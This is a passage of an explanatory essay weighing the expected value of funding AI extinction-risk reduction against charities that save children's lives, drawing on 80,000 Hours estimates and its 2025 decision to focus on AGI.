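People who object to acting on such figures can point to other uses for the money. 80,000 Hours cites charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, so $10 million would save about 3,300 children. A $10 million AI programme would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2.4 million to save as many lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today.

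If the risk from AI is 3% and a programme removes a ten-thousandth of it, the programme does seven times better than charities that would save 3,300 children. If it removes only a millionth of the risk, it does fourteen times worse. Nobody has evidence to show which reduction is realistic, and some AI research might even increase the danger by making systems more capable. The choice between the charities and the programme therefore depends on a guess, and too high a guess will favour the programme.

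Even well-studied programmes can look better than they are. 80,000 Hours describes a comparison of health treatments, based on randomised trials, in which errors in the analysis inflated the top result. The best treatments stayed at the top after researchers corrected the errors. With AI, there are no trials that would let anyone find or correct a similar mistake.

Across society, AI seems to have taken less from better-known causes than some people fear, since climate work alone gets $1.6 trillion and only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. But when a single organisation with a fixed budget prioritises AI, it has less to spend on other causes. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI and stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to it. It still publishes views on global health and factory farming but warns that they probably won't stay current,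 so anyone who uses its list to choose between AI and malaria will increasingly be comparing a recent judgment with an old one.
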